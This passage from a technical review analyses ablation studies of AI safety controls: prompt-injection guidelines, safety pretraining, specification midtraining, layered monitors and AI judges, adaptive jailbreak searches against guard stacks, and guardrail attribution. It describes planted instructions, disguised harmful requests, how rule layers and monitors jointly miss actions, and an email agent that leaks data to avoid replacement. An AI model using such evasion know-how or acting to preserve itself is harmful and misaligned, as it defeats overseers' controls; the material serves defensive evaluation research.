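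The test may also never trigger the rule. Chun and Elkins checked that the models' decisions could change. When an admissible fact changed enough to reverse the correct decision, such as a credit score rising from 672 to 700, the models responded correctly 82.2% of the time. A planted instruction to approve moved decisions by 51 points. But the nine main cases had clear answers, and sympathy seems more likely to matter in a borderline case. They also tried three ambiguous cases, and decisions shifted by 8.2 points (−1.5 to +17.9) in the one about whether a student had made "substantial progress". That shift could be chance, but a team should check cases like this one before deleting the rule.

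Another useful test is to reverse the clause and tell the models that hardship may count in an applicant's favor. If approvals then rise, that part of the prompt does affect the models' decisions, and the test can detect the effect. The null result from deletion would then mean that the models' default behavior already matches the original rule. If approvals don't change, the clause may have no influence, or the cases may be too clear-cut for it to matter.

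### Four versions of a security guideline

Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, compared four guidelines that give the model different instructions. The model recommended wireless earbuds based on 40 documents, one of which contained a planted instruction to recommend the brand Edifier. The planted instruction backfired on two Claude models. Opus 4.6 put Edifier in its top two in 54% of trials without the planted instruction and 8% with it. For Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 26% to 8%. A good guideline would restore the rates to 54% and 26%. Each figure below comes from 50 trials with the planted instruction.

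| Guideline | Content | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 8% | 8% |
| D1 | general warning about advertising, spam and manipulation | 12% | 2% |
| D2 | specific warning to ignore planted instructions | 20% | 6% |
| D3 | the specific warning, plus five criteria for judging earbuds | 34% | 6% |
| D4 | the five criteria only | 36% | 22% |

Leaving out D1, this is another two-by-two design, whose factors are the specific warning and the criteria (noise cancelling, battery, codec, water resistance and price). On Opus, the criteria add 28 points alone and 14 alongside the warning. The warning adds 12 points alone and subtracts 2 alongside the criteria. The effect of the criteria is much larger than chance would plausibly produce, but the warning's 12 points could be due to chance (p ≈ .15), as could the interaction of −14 points (standard error about 12).

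On Sonnet, the rate was 22% with the criteria alone (D4) and 6% with the warning added (D3). Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about .04 for that difference, before any correction for the number of comparisons. As printed in the paper, D1 to D3 also open with a heading that says the model must comply with a security guideline, while D4 has no heading and is much shorter. If the difference is real, the warning may have made things worse, but the heading or the length could also explain the drop. Testing a version with the heading, neutral filler and the criteria would help to separate these explanations.

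Paeng labels D1 as having no decision criteria, which is also a little misleading because D1 tells the model to rely on "objective specifications", though it doesn't list them.

The experiment also lacks a run with the criteria but without the planted instruction. Edifier's earbuds have competitive specifications, so a list of specifications might raise their recommendation rate in any collection of documents. D4 may have made Opus treat Edifier fairly again, or it may have given the brand an unrelated advantage that offset part of the penalty. Because the outcome is a recommendation rate, a higher value isn't automatically safer.

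As with the defensive prompt in *SafeRedirect*, the results differ between models, so a team would have to repeat the ablation for each model it uses. *MedConstBench* (2026), a medical ethics benchmark, includes a procedure for selecting a constitution (a written set of principles) for each model. It scores the model with each of several constitutions and with none. It rejects any constitution that lowers the model's score on any principle by more than 0.1, then picks the remaining one with the best score on the deployer's top-priority principle.

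### Leaving out a training stage

Developers train a language model in several stages. Pretraining, by far the largest, teaches it to predict text. Fine-tuning then trains it on examples of the behavior the developer wants. Some developers add midtraining between the two, with more documents on selected subjects. To measure what one stage contributes, a team has to return to the model as it was before that stage, skip the stage, and repeat all the later ones.

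The retrained model should see as much data as the original, so that the amount of training doesn't also change. If the team removes 190 million tokens (word fragments) of safety documents, it should replace them with the same amount of unrelated text. Neutral filler serves the same purpose in a prompt.

R(S) also depends on the order of training stages, because each stage changes the model that the next one starts from. For filters that are simply on or off, R(S) depends only on which ones are in S. Three training stages allow eight selections if order is ignored and 16 sequences if it is counted.

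The team also needs several training runs per condition. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so the same recipe produces somewhat different models each time. The seed is the number that fixes those choices. If σ is the standard deviation of the harm rate between runs of one recipe, and the team trains s models for each of two recipes, the standard error of the difference is at least:

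σ × √(2 / s)

If the standard deviation between training runs is σ = 5 points, the standard error of the difference between two recipes is at least 7.1 points with one run per recipe and 3.5 with four. More test prompts can't reduce it below these values, because they only measure the same models more precisely.

Retraining a model without a safety stage is expensive. Weakening a finished model's safety behavior, by fine-tuning it on harmful examples or editing its weights, is cheaper, but it measures how hard the behavior is to remove rather than what the stage contributed. It may also damage things that the safety stage never taught, and a model that skipped the stage would have learned differently from all the training that followed. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) shows how the two experiments can be combined. After edits that weakened refusals,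 models whose pretraining had included several safety measures together still refused more of the harmful requests.

### Safety pretraining, one ingredient at a time

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) retrained a small 1.7-billion-parameter model with progressively more kinds of safety data. They then fine-tuned each version for safety, gave it ordinary fine-tuning on math problems, and measured how often attacks succeeded.

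| Pretraining data | Attack success | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| unfiltered web text | 38.8% | |
| only text rated fully safe | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| plus harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| plus moral education texts | 20.0% | −5.1 |

Moral education reduced attack success the least of the three additions, both in percentage points and as a share of the remaining attacks (20%, against 25% for refusals and 23% for rewritten text), although Maini and colleagues write that it brought the largest gain. The last row, which adds moral education, has the lowest attack success because it also includes everything else.

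Even the correct figures come from only one order of adding the data. The moral education texts were rewritten from the refusal dialogues, so the two probably overlap, and moral education might have scored higher if it had been added first.

The results also depend on when the team measures. Just after safety fine-tuning, all the models resisted attacks about equally well, so a leave-one-out test would have shown almost no contribution from safety pretraining. After the math fine-tuning, attack success nearly quadrupled for the ordinary model but rose only slightly for the safety-pretrained models. The two stages gave overlapping protection, so the effect of safety pretraining became visible only once later training had weakened the safety fine-tuning. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model should care about the second measurement.

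Surprisingly, the second row of the table shows that removing unsafe text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports better results for filtering. Its filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to remove the protection. Filtering also complemented circuit-breaking, a later form of safety training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The findings may be compatible, since a model that lacks dangerous knowledge is protected in a different way from one that declines to help. But the term "filtering" clearly covers several controls with different effects.

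Maini and colleagues also tested a special tag that marks harmful text during training, so that a search procedure called SafeBeam can later steer away from outputs likely to trigger the tag. Attack success after the math fine-tuning was about 8% with the tag in pretraining and about 30% with the tag only in fine-tuning. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of starting early, because models with the tag in pretraining also saw it in fine-tuning. The model with the 8% rate may also have had the other new data, since the complete system's rate is roughly the same.

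Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested timing more directly. They pretrained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety measures at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. Models without these measures saw only safe text. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models straight after pretraining, and safe text alone gave the least safe. With SafeBeam, a control that acts when the model is in use, starting at the beginning was best. The best time to introduce the training measures therefore depended on whether SafeBeam was used.

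This comparison still doesn't separate timing from quantity, because starting the safety measures at 20% of training leaves 480 billion tokens of training with them, while starting at 60% leaves 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently produce safer models, which is a fair argument against quantity as the whole explanation. The attack results have an error range over "5 seeds", but these appear to be five samples of text from each model, so the range doesn't measure how much retraining the models would change the results.

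### Training on a written specification

Training a model on a written constitution combines clauses with training stages. In 2023, Kundu and colleagues, working on Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, compared detailed constitutions with a single general principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the general principle worked quite well, but warns that the model fills in what "good for humanity" means from its earlier training data. A null result is therefore ambiguous here too, since detailed clauses can look unnecessary because the model already has a version of them from elsewhere.

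In later work, *C3AI* (2025) tested a more specific change by selecting 15 of 58 Anthropic principles and training a model on those. This amounts to removing the other 43 as a block, so the test can show whether the 15 are enough, but not which of the 43 would have helped.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added detailed subrules. The last two had equal length, and the amount of training data was the same for all three. Both additions reduced harmful behavior. They also reduced cases in which the model twisted its own safety policy to justify a harmful act:

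| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| rules only | 20% | 6% |
| rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

The two longer specifications match in length, so extra text can't explain why reasons did better than subrules on this measure. However, the measure comes from an analysis of the models' written reasoning, so it doesn't measure harm directly.

Li and colleagues also tested the training stages separately. A model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this through harmful acts, such as leaking data. Midtraining on documents about the specification, followed by fine-tuning on examples, cut the rate of harmful behavior from 68% to 5% on Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% on Qwen3-32B, averaged over four training seeds. Neither stage alone lowered the rates as much. Fine-tuning on examples with written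 reasoning, but without midtraining, left them at 48% and 14%. With far more of those examples, however, fine-tuning alone matched the combination on Qwen3-32B, and both rates were near zero. Midtraining's leave-one-out score on that model therefore falls towards zero as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, though this comparison used only one seed.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models assigned crews to fictional trading ships under a charter of seven clauses. Midtraining covered all seven, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. After fine-tuning, models midtrained on the charter followed those five no better than models midtrained on unrelated text. For the other two clauses, midtraining on the charter raised adherence from 19% to 53% on GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% on Gemma 3 27B.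 These gains shrank when the researchers replaced demonstrations of the two clauses in the midtraining documents with the same amount of description. Averaging adherence over all seven clauses would have hidden most of these differences.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. The model midtrained on the charter then followed it 90% of the time when the two conflicted. When they changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favor profit, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so an ablation that measured only what models said about their rules would have missed the change. Paeng saw a similar gap between statements and behavior when Opus had to check each document for planted instructions. It promised to treat Edifier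 fairly in 96% of trials and recommended it in 4%.

The two midtraining studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues found large gains when the fine-tuning examples agreed with the specification, and Baines and colleagues found that a few contradictory examples could undo such gains. The charter's clauses were also invented, so the models had no earlier knowledge of them, whereas pretraining will have taught any model something about why leaking data is wrong. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of the leading AI companies. The fine-tuning method also matters. On a Gemma 4 model, midtraining raised adherence to the charter by 34% when they fine-tuned on examples, but by only 8% when they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

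## Do overlapping controls fail on the same cases?

The usual argument for layering controls is that their miss rates multiply. If an input filter misses 10% of attacks and an action monitor also misses 10%, together they should miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, this holds only if the controls fail independently. In this example, the monitor would have to miss 10% of the attacks that get past the filter, the same rate as for attacks overall. If the monitor misses the same attacks as the filter, the pair still misses 10%.

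Suppose two controls with miss rates p₁ and p₂ see the same inputs, and either can block an attack. Their joint miss rate P, the share of harmful cases that both miss, is:

P = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two controls' misses. It is zero if they fail independently, positive if they tend to miss the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. When both controls miss 10%, the square root is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 3.7%. Adding the second control then lowers the miss rate by 6.3 percentage points instead of 9. Positive correlation shrinks a control's contribution, but the control still contributes unless it catches nothing that the other misses.

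### Why separately built controls fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they tried to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions from the same specification and deciding each output by a vote among the versions. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the versions don't necessarily fail independently, even if the teams work independently.

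Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

P = p² + Var(θ)

The average of θ is p, the failure rate of a typical program. The variance of θ, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would predict, even if the teams worked independently.

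Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, so two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

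The same mathematics applies to controls. Suppose half of the harmful commands a coding agent proposes are plainly written and half are disguised. Monitors built by method A miss 2% of the plain commands and 18% of the disguised ones, while monitors built by method B have the reverse rates. Every monitor therefore misses 10% of the harmful commands overall.

| Two monitors | Both miss a plain command | Both miss a disguised command | Joint miss rate |
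|---|---|---|---|
| both built by method A | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% |
| one built by each method | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| independent | | | 1.00% |

Controls built with different tools can still share weaknesses. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote many versions of a program, and at least two versions failed together on 429 test inputs. About 115 such inputs would be expected if the versions failed independently. Using different agents, models or programming languages did not reliably make the versions fail on different inputs.

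Controls can also fail together because a single event disables them all, which engineers call common-cause failure. The three local checks in MAS-Guard, for example, all run on one model and would all stop working if it went down. The standard way to allow for this is the beta factor, β, the share of one component's failures whose cause also disables the other. For two similar components that each fail with probability p:

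P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The beta factor matters most for reliable components. If two components each fail 0.1% of the time and β is 10%, both fail together about 0.01% of the time, which is roughly 100 times the rate obtained by multiplying their failure rates.

### A rule layer and four AI judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often controls on AI agents miss the same harmful actions. The test set contained 1,119 possible agent actions, 560 of them labeled as ones a control should block. One control was a rule layer that compares an action's text with 174 patterns. The other four were AI models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each control judged every action separately, so Yang could work out what any combination would have missed.

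| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) | −0.02 |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) | 0.43 |

To compare such pairs, Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, each with the pair's average miss rate, that would give the same joint miss rate:

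n = ln P / ln g, where g = √(p₁p₂)

For Haiku and Opus, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 = 1.32, so the second judge adds about a third of what an independent layer would. For the rule layer and Opus, n is 2.06.

The smallest possible value, or floor, is ln(the smaller miss rate) / ln g. A pair reaches the floor when the less accurate control misses every case that the more accurate one misses. The floor is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus, because their miss rates are equal, and 1.06 for the rule layer and Opus.

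Without the floor, a high score could be mistaken for independence when the miss rates are far apart. Yang also tested a weak list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the harmful actions. Its pairs with the judges score between 1.91 and 1.97, but complete overlap would have scored almost as high, because their floors are between 1.83 and 1.88.

Two judges together counted as 1.21 to 1.57 layers, depending on the pair, while the rule layer and one judge counted as 1.80 to 2.13. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. When Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, pairing it with each of the other four gave 1.31 to 1.43 layers.

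The result for the rule layer is encouraging but doesn't prove independence. The rule layer and Opus shared only seven misses, so the estimate is imprecise. When the rule layer misses an action, the odds that Opus misses it too could be anywhere from nearly two-thirds lower to 79% higher (90% interval). The rule layer also comes from an earlier project of Yang's, whose team tuned it on 300 of the actions and patched it after finding gaps with another 630. It missed 52.9% of the 87 harmful actions in a third set, which covered cloud services and other subjects that the rules did not target. Yang also tested the controls on risky code snippets from another research team. Every control missed most of them, and when the rule layer was paired with another control, their misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

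The reason the judges miss the same actions is less clear. If we treat the overlap between Haiku and Opus as common-cause failure, the formula gives a beta factor of about 46%. But differences in difficulty between actions could produce the same figures without a common cause. Yang estimated each action's difficulty from how many of the other controls missed it. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which controls Yang used for the estimate and how Yang counted a miss.

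The judges' individual miss rates were less stable than the pattern of overlap. When Yang reran the Claude judges with their versions fixed, Opus 4.8 missed 72 harmful actions, compared with 48 in an earlier collection recorded under the same version. Pairs of judges still overlapped heavily in what they missed, and pairs that included the rule layer did not. In the main collection, the results labeled "Opus" came from two models, because Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches sent to Opus 5. For most of those batches, the switch showed only in a log of which model had answered, so a team running an ablation should keep one.

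### Better alone, no better in the stack

In Yang's data, a control's solo miss rate is also a poor predictor of its marginal contribution. Adding a pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's solo miss rate by a fifth, from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions sent to human review as misses. But when the rule layer worked alongside any three of the judges, the pack caught nothing that the stack had been missing. Almost all of the pack's effect was on the cloud-services test set, where all four judges already caught every harmful action that the pack enabled the rule layer to catch.

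The pack therefore adds nothing to those stacks, although it would help a team with no judges. Because it caught only cases that the judges already caught, the judges also missed a larger share of the rule layer's remaining misses.

Adding a different kind of control to three judges helped much more than adding a fourth judge. The four possible trios of judges each missed between 19 and 32 harmful actions. The rule layer caught 17 to 28 of these, while the fourth judge caught 0 to 13. Yet on its own, the rule layer had a slightly higher miss rate than the judges' average of 13.3%.

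Yang tested only one rule pack, and a different pack that covered a weakness shared by the judges might have done better. To find such a weakness, a team would have to look at the actions that the whole stack misses rather than those that the rule layer misses, because the judges already catch most of the latter.

### Does "send it to a human" count as a catch?

The controls in Yang's study could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it for human review. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review, while the other judges each sent between 2 and 17. Yang had no human reviewers, so the study scores review verdicts both as blocking the action and as allowing it.

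| Finding | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's solo miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| its correlation with the Claude judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| harmful actions it catches that all three Claude judges miss | 21 | 13 |
| equivalent layers in its pairs with them | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| comparisons on the largest test set in which the rule layer with one judge significantly beats two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

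Yang reports that counting review as a catch reversed five conclusions, each time in GPT-5.5's favor. "Reversed" slightly overstates the effect, because GPT-5.5 has the lowest miss rate of the four judges whether or not review counts as a catch, and it still adds 13 catches to the other three. But its lead over Opus shrinks from nine points to one, and the change from 1.4% to 9.8% is large enough to alter a decision about which judge to keep.

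The true figure depends on how many harmful actions the reviewers stop. GPT-5.5 missed 8 harmful actions and sent 47 to reviewers. If reviewers stop a share h of those 47, the effective miss rate is (8 + 47 × (1 − h)) / 560. Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the effective miss rate would be 8.7%, close to the pessimistic figure. Reviewers might do better if they knew that a judge had flagged the action, so a team should measure h in its own system.

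### Three questions about a pair of controls

Yang used a fixed set of actions, but real attackers can change their approach when something blocks them. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied attackers who adapt to the controls they face. They argue that asking whether two controls fail together then becomes three separate questions:

- **Same requests:** if the attacker tailors a separate prompt to each control, do the same harmful requests get past both?
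- **Same input:** does one prompt get past both controls?
- **Whole stack:** how often does an attacker succeed against the assembled stack?

A harmful request might get past a filter in one wording and past a guard model in another, so both controls are vulnerable to the same request. But if each control blocks the wording that gets past the other, neither wording gets past both. An attacker targeting both controls might or might not find a third wording that does. The identity for joint misses covers only whether a single input gets past both controls.

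Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven controls around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. A guard model classified prompts and responses, a likelihood filter blocked improbable text, and another filter looked for odd tokens. Two probes read the model's internal activations, and an added prompt encouraged the model to refuse. The last control, an aggregator, ran several altered copies of each prompt and returned a response from the majority. The main attack was an automated search for prompts that would make the model comply with 100 harmful requests. They ran it three times against each control.

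### Same requests, same inputs

Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment gives no evidence that any two of the controls, leaving out the guard model, share a weakness beyond what the attack produces without them. For the 15 pairs of these controls, correlations on the same requests ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When the researchers attacked the model with no controls, two separate runs correlated at 0.62 on average. No pair of controls exceeded this baseline by more than 0.03, while the typical confidence interval for a pair was 0.34 wide.

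Much of the correlation came from differences in difficulty between requests, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, because the AI model without controls answers some harmful requests much more readily than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded without controls, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

Every request that got past the guard model also got past the likelihood filter, even though the guard's correlations with the other controls were only 0.01 to 0.11. The guard let through 3% of requests and the filter let through 72%. With rates that far apart, the highest possible correlation is about 0.11, which these two controls reached. The guard's low correlations therefore don't show that it failed independently. Studies should report the highest possible correlation beside the measured one, as they should Yang's floor.

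To see whether controls fail on the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 attack prompts through every control. The likelihood filter and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any of the prompts. The results with either control were the same as with no controls, so neither helped against these prompts. A team that saw only the correlation might keep one of the two, thinking that they do the same job.

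### Attacking the whole stack

With all seven controls on, 2.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone, a difference well within chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also tested the other six without the guard:

| Six controls without the guard | Attack success |
|---|---|
| the strongest one alone | 64.7% |
| prediction: requests that got past each of the six separately | 47.3% |
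| measured: the six together, attacked directly | 57.3% |

The prediction was too optimistic by 10 points. Four pairs of controls gave a similar result, with gaps of 6.7 to 8.7 points, and none of those pairs did better than its stronger member alone. (Simply multiplying the six rates would have predicted about 14%, mainly because the attack sometimes fails even without controls and multiplication counts that failure six times.)

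Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the controls, but randomness in the attack could also produce it. With no controls, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests, and separate runs correlated at 0.62. By the identity, two such runs would both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67% of requests. This method would therefore predict 67% for a pair of controls that did nothing, while an attack on the pair would succeed 74% of the time. That seven-point gap is about as large as the ones they found. Combining separate results still makes the stack look safer than it is, so the practical warning holds, but the gaps don't show that the controls interfere with one another.

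The evidence for interactions is stronger for harmless prompts. At least one control, used alone, led to a refusal on 60 of 100 such prompts, but the full stack refused 83, including 23 that the model would have answered with any single control in place. Two of the controls change how the model generates its answer, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

Overlap between controls reduces false alarms, because a single control is enough to cause one. The seven controls refused 60 harmless prompts between them, but would have refused 81 if their refusals had been independent. Extra refusals in the assembled stack cancelled that benefit. The full stack refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with 26% for the guard alone, with no measurable gain against this attack.

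### The best control under one attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the test with a different attack method, which tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the main search.

| Control | Attack success, 720-prompt search | Attack success, 24-prompt search |
|---|---|---|
| none | 74% | 22% |
| guard model | 3% | 19% |
| prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
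| aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |

The guard let through 3% of attempts under one method and 19% under the other, although the second method made far fewer. About 81% of the second method's attempts failed with the guard, which Alotaibi and Ahmed cite as evidence that it is still useful, but 78% failed with no controls. The guard's add-one-in score therefore falls from 71 points under the first method to 3 under the second, and those 3 points could be chance.

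The prompt that encourages refusal shows the opposite pattern. It had no effect on the 720-prompt search but cut the success of the 24-prompt search by about two-thirds, more than any other control. A team that ran its ablation against only the longer search would have kept the guard and dropped the refusal prompt.

These scores come from separate searches against each control, so they don't measure how a control performs on a fixed set of prompts. An attacker might also combine the two methods, but the study did not test this.

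### Why the two studies differ

Yang found that a rule layer and an AI judge fail almost independently, while Alotaibi and Ahmed found no sign that the combination of controls matters. These findings are compatible because Yang measured misses on the same input, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed's main comparison covered the same requests but not the same inputs. When they did use the same inputs, four of their seven controls blocked few or none of the prompts, and pairing two controls doesn't test whether different methods help if one of them never acts.

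Yang sees a match between the judges' correlations and the range of 0.30 to 0.75 in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. The match is weaker than it looks because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed have since explained, that version described controls as failing on the same inputs when each had faced different ones. Its attacks also shared random settings, which could make two runs nearly identical regardless of what the controls did.

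Each study also has a limitation that the other avoids. Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attackers, but their target was a small, old model that is easy to attack. When they repeated the work on Llama-2-7B, another 2023 model that refuses more readily, the attack without controls succeeded on only about 15% of requests. The baseline correlation then varied from 0.17 to 0.50 between pairs of runs, too much for a useful comparison. Yang tested much more recent judges on actions by agents, but no attacker adjusted the actions to get past the judges.

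That matters most for the rule layer, because an attacker who knows the rules can write a harmful action that matches none of them. The rule layer's miss rate would then rise to 100%, and its joint miss rate with Opus would be at least 10.5%, about eight times the 1.3% that Yang measured. The joint rate could be higher because the attacker also controls the text that Opus reads. A near-zero correlation on a fixed set of actions does not measure how hard it would be to find an action that both controls miss.

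### What shared misses add to an ablation

A record of each control's verdict on each case can replace many ablation runs. Yang's five controls have 32 possible combinations, and running each control once over the test set is enough to calculate the miss rate of every combination. Such a record would also show, without extra runs, overlap between controls in different blocks, which the two-stage plan for 24 controls could miss.

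This shortcut works only for controls that judge the same inputs and leave them unchanged. It can't predict the effect of removing safety training, a written rule or a stage that decides which inputs another stage receives. It also wouldn't show the extra refusals in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. To measure these effects, the team has to run the altered stack.

Neither method predicts what an adaptive attacker would achieve, because the attacker chooses the cases. On Yang's test set, removing the rule layer and leaving Opus on its own raises the miss rate by 9.2 points, but removing it might change nothing against an attacker who has already learned to avoid the rules. Removing a control can also allow new attacks that a fixed test set doesn't contain, because its author wrote it with either the full stack or no stack in mind.

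A team can run an ablation against adaptive attackers by attacking each selection of controls afresh, but this takes a very large number of prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main search evaluated 1.73 million candidate prompts to cover eight selections, the seven controls one at a time and the bare model. Covering all 128 selections at the same rate would take about 28 million. A more practical approach is to use the shared misses to choose a few promising stacks, then attack those directly with more than one method and several runs of each. The number of runs can change the result. With two runs on Llama-2, the baseline correlation was 0.50 and no pair of controls exceeded it. Adding a third run lowered the average to 0.30, and eight pairs exceeded it.

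## What else can pass for a control's effect?

When few attacks succeed against a guarded system, a team may credit the controls with refusals that came from the model. Comparing runs with a control on and off avoids that mistake, but only if nothing else differs between the runs. In practice, the agent may have stopped working in one run, a list may have come out in a different order, or the grader may have made different errors.

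### Refusals that come from the model

If a guardrail lets a harmful request through, the model may still refuse it because of its safety training. Results for guarded systems often give only a total that combines the guardrail's blocks with the model's own refusals.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the two kinds of refusal separately. They put a text classifier, WildGuard, in front of two small open models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, which accept both text and images. When WildGuard blocked a request, the system returned a fixed message and the model never saw the request. Counting that message gives the guardrail's blocks, and an AI judge counted the model's refusals among the remaining requests. The guardrail's share of the refusals depended on what it got to read:

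| What the guardrail received | Its blocks, of 100 | Model's refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | all | 0% |
| a disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| the plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The third row could not occur in deployment, because a real guardrail doesn't have access to the request the attacker has disguised. But a test can create it by accident. The published code for ECSO, a defence that makes a model recheck its answers to prompts with images, stores only one version of each prompt, so anyone who reuses it may give the defence the plain request. ECSO's largest measured benefit was 63 percentage points when it read the plain request and 3 points, which could be due to chance, when it read what the attacker sent.

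A guardrail's share of refusals is also not its share of the harm prevented, because the model would have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. For disguised requests, the results with and without WildGuard were:

| Model and disguise | Guardrail's share of refusals | Attack success without it | With it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, first | 45% | 57% | 48% | 9 points |
| InternVL3, second | 41% | 39% | 25% | 14 |
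| Pixtral, first | 44% | 60% | 44% | 16 |
| Pixtral, second | 41% | 51% | 31% | 20 |

In the first row, WildGuard blocked 28 requests but lowered attack success by only 9 points, so about 19 of those requests would probably have failed anyway. That row has the largest share of refusals and the smallest benefit.

A guardrail that blocks nothing can also go unnoticed if the model itself refuses nearly everything. When harmful requests were in images, InternVL3 refused 91 of 100 with no help from its text-only guardrail. With a guardrail that reads images, the system refused all 100, 99 of them through the guardrail, so the two systems look almost equally safe. On Pixtral, which refuses far less, the image-reading guardrail cut attack success from 60% to 2%, while two text-only guardrails left it at 59% and 61%.

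The remedy is to run the same model with the guardrail off, and to give the guardrail only the input it would receive in deployment. Splitting the refusals requires no extra data, since the saved responses already contain the fixed message. Harmless requests also need testing, because on the Gemini models in the study, the setup with the best safety result refused 74% to 100% of them.

### The order of a tool list

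*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) shows that an irrelevant detail, the order in which an agent sees its tools, can change the results of an ablation. The paper uses Agent Security Bench, a set of 400 cases in which an agent has a task, some harmless tools and one tool planted by an attacker. The benchmark's code passes the tools through a Python data structure with no fixed order, so which tool the agent sees first depends on Python's hash seed, a number that normally changes each time the program starts.

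Each of seven open models gave identical results when rerun with the same seed on the same server. Using a different seed changed up to 17% of a model's verdicts, but its attack success rate moved by at most 5 points because changes in opposite directions cancelled. Fixing the order of the tools removes this variation but can introduce a bias. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success was 29.5% with the tools in reverse alphabetical order and 48.2% in alphabetical order, because the benchmark's naming convention puts the attacker's tool first alphabetically.

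To check whether a control's measured effect could come from such details, Bounite and Iklassov run the system with and without the control at two seeds. They count the verdicts that change with the seed in each version and add the two shares to get a margin:

margin = (changed verdicts without the control + changed verdicts with it) / number of cases

Each changed verdict can move an attack success rate by only one case, so even if every change went in the same direction, the measured effect could not move by more than the margin. The researchers attribute an effect to the control only if it exceeds the margin at both seeds.

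The sandwich defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result, lowered attack success on Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 points with the other. Changing the seed changed 59 verdicts without the defence and 44 with it, which gives a margin of 103/400, or 25.8 points. Both reductions are far smaller than this margin.

They applied the test to three defences on six models. Across these 18 combinations, the margins ranged from 3.2 to 25.8 points, and five effects passed the test. Below, "warning" means a warning wrapped around the task, and "delimiters" means markers that show where the task begins and ends.

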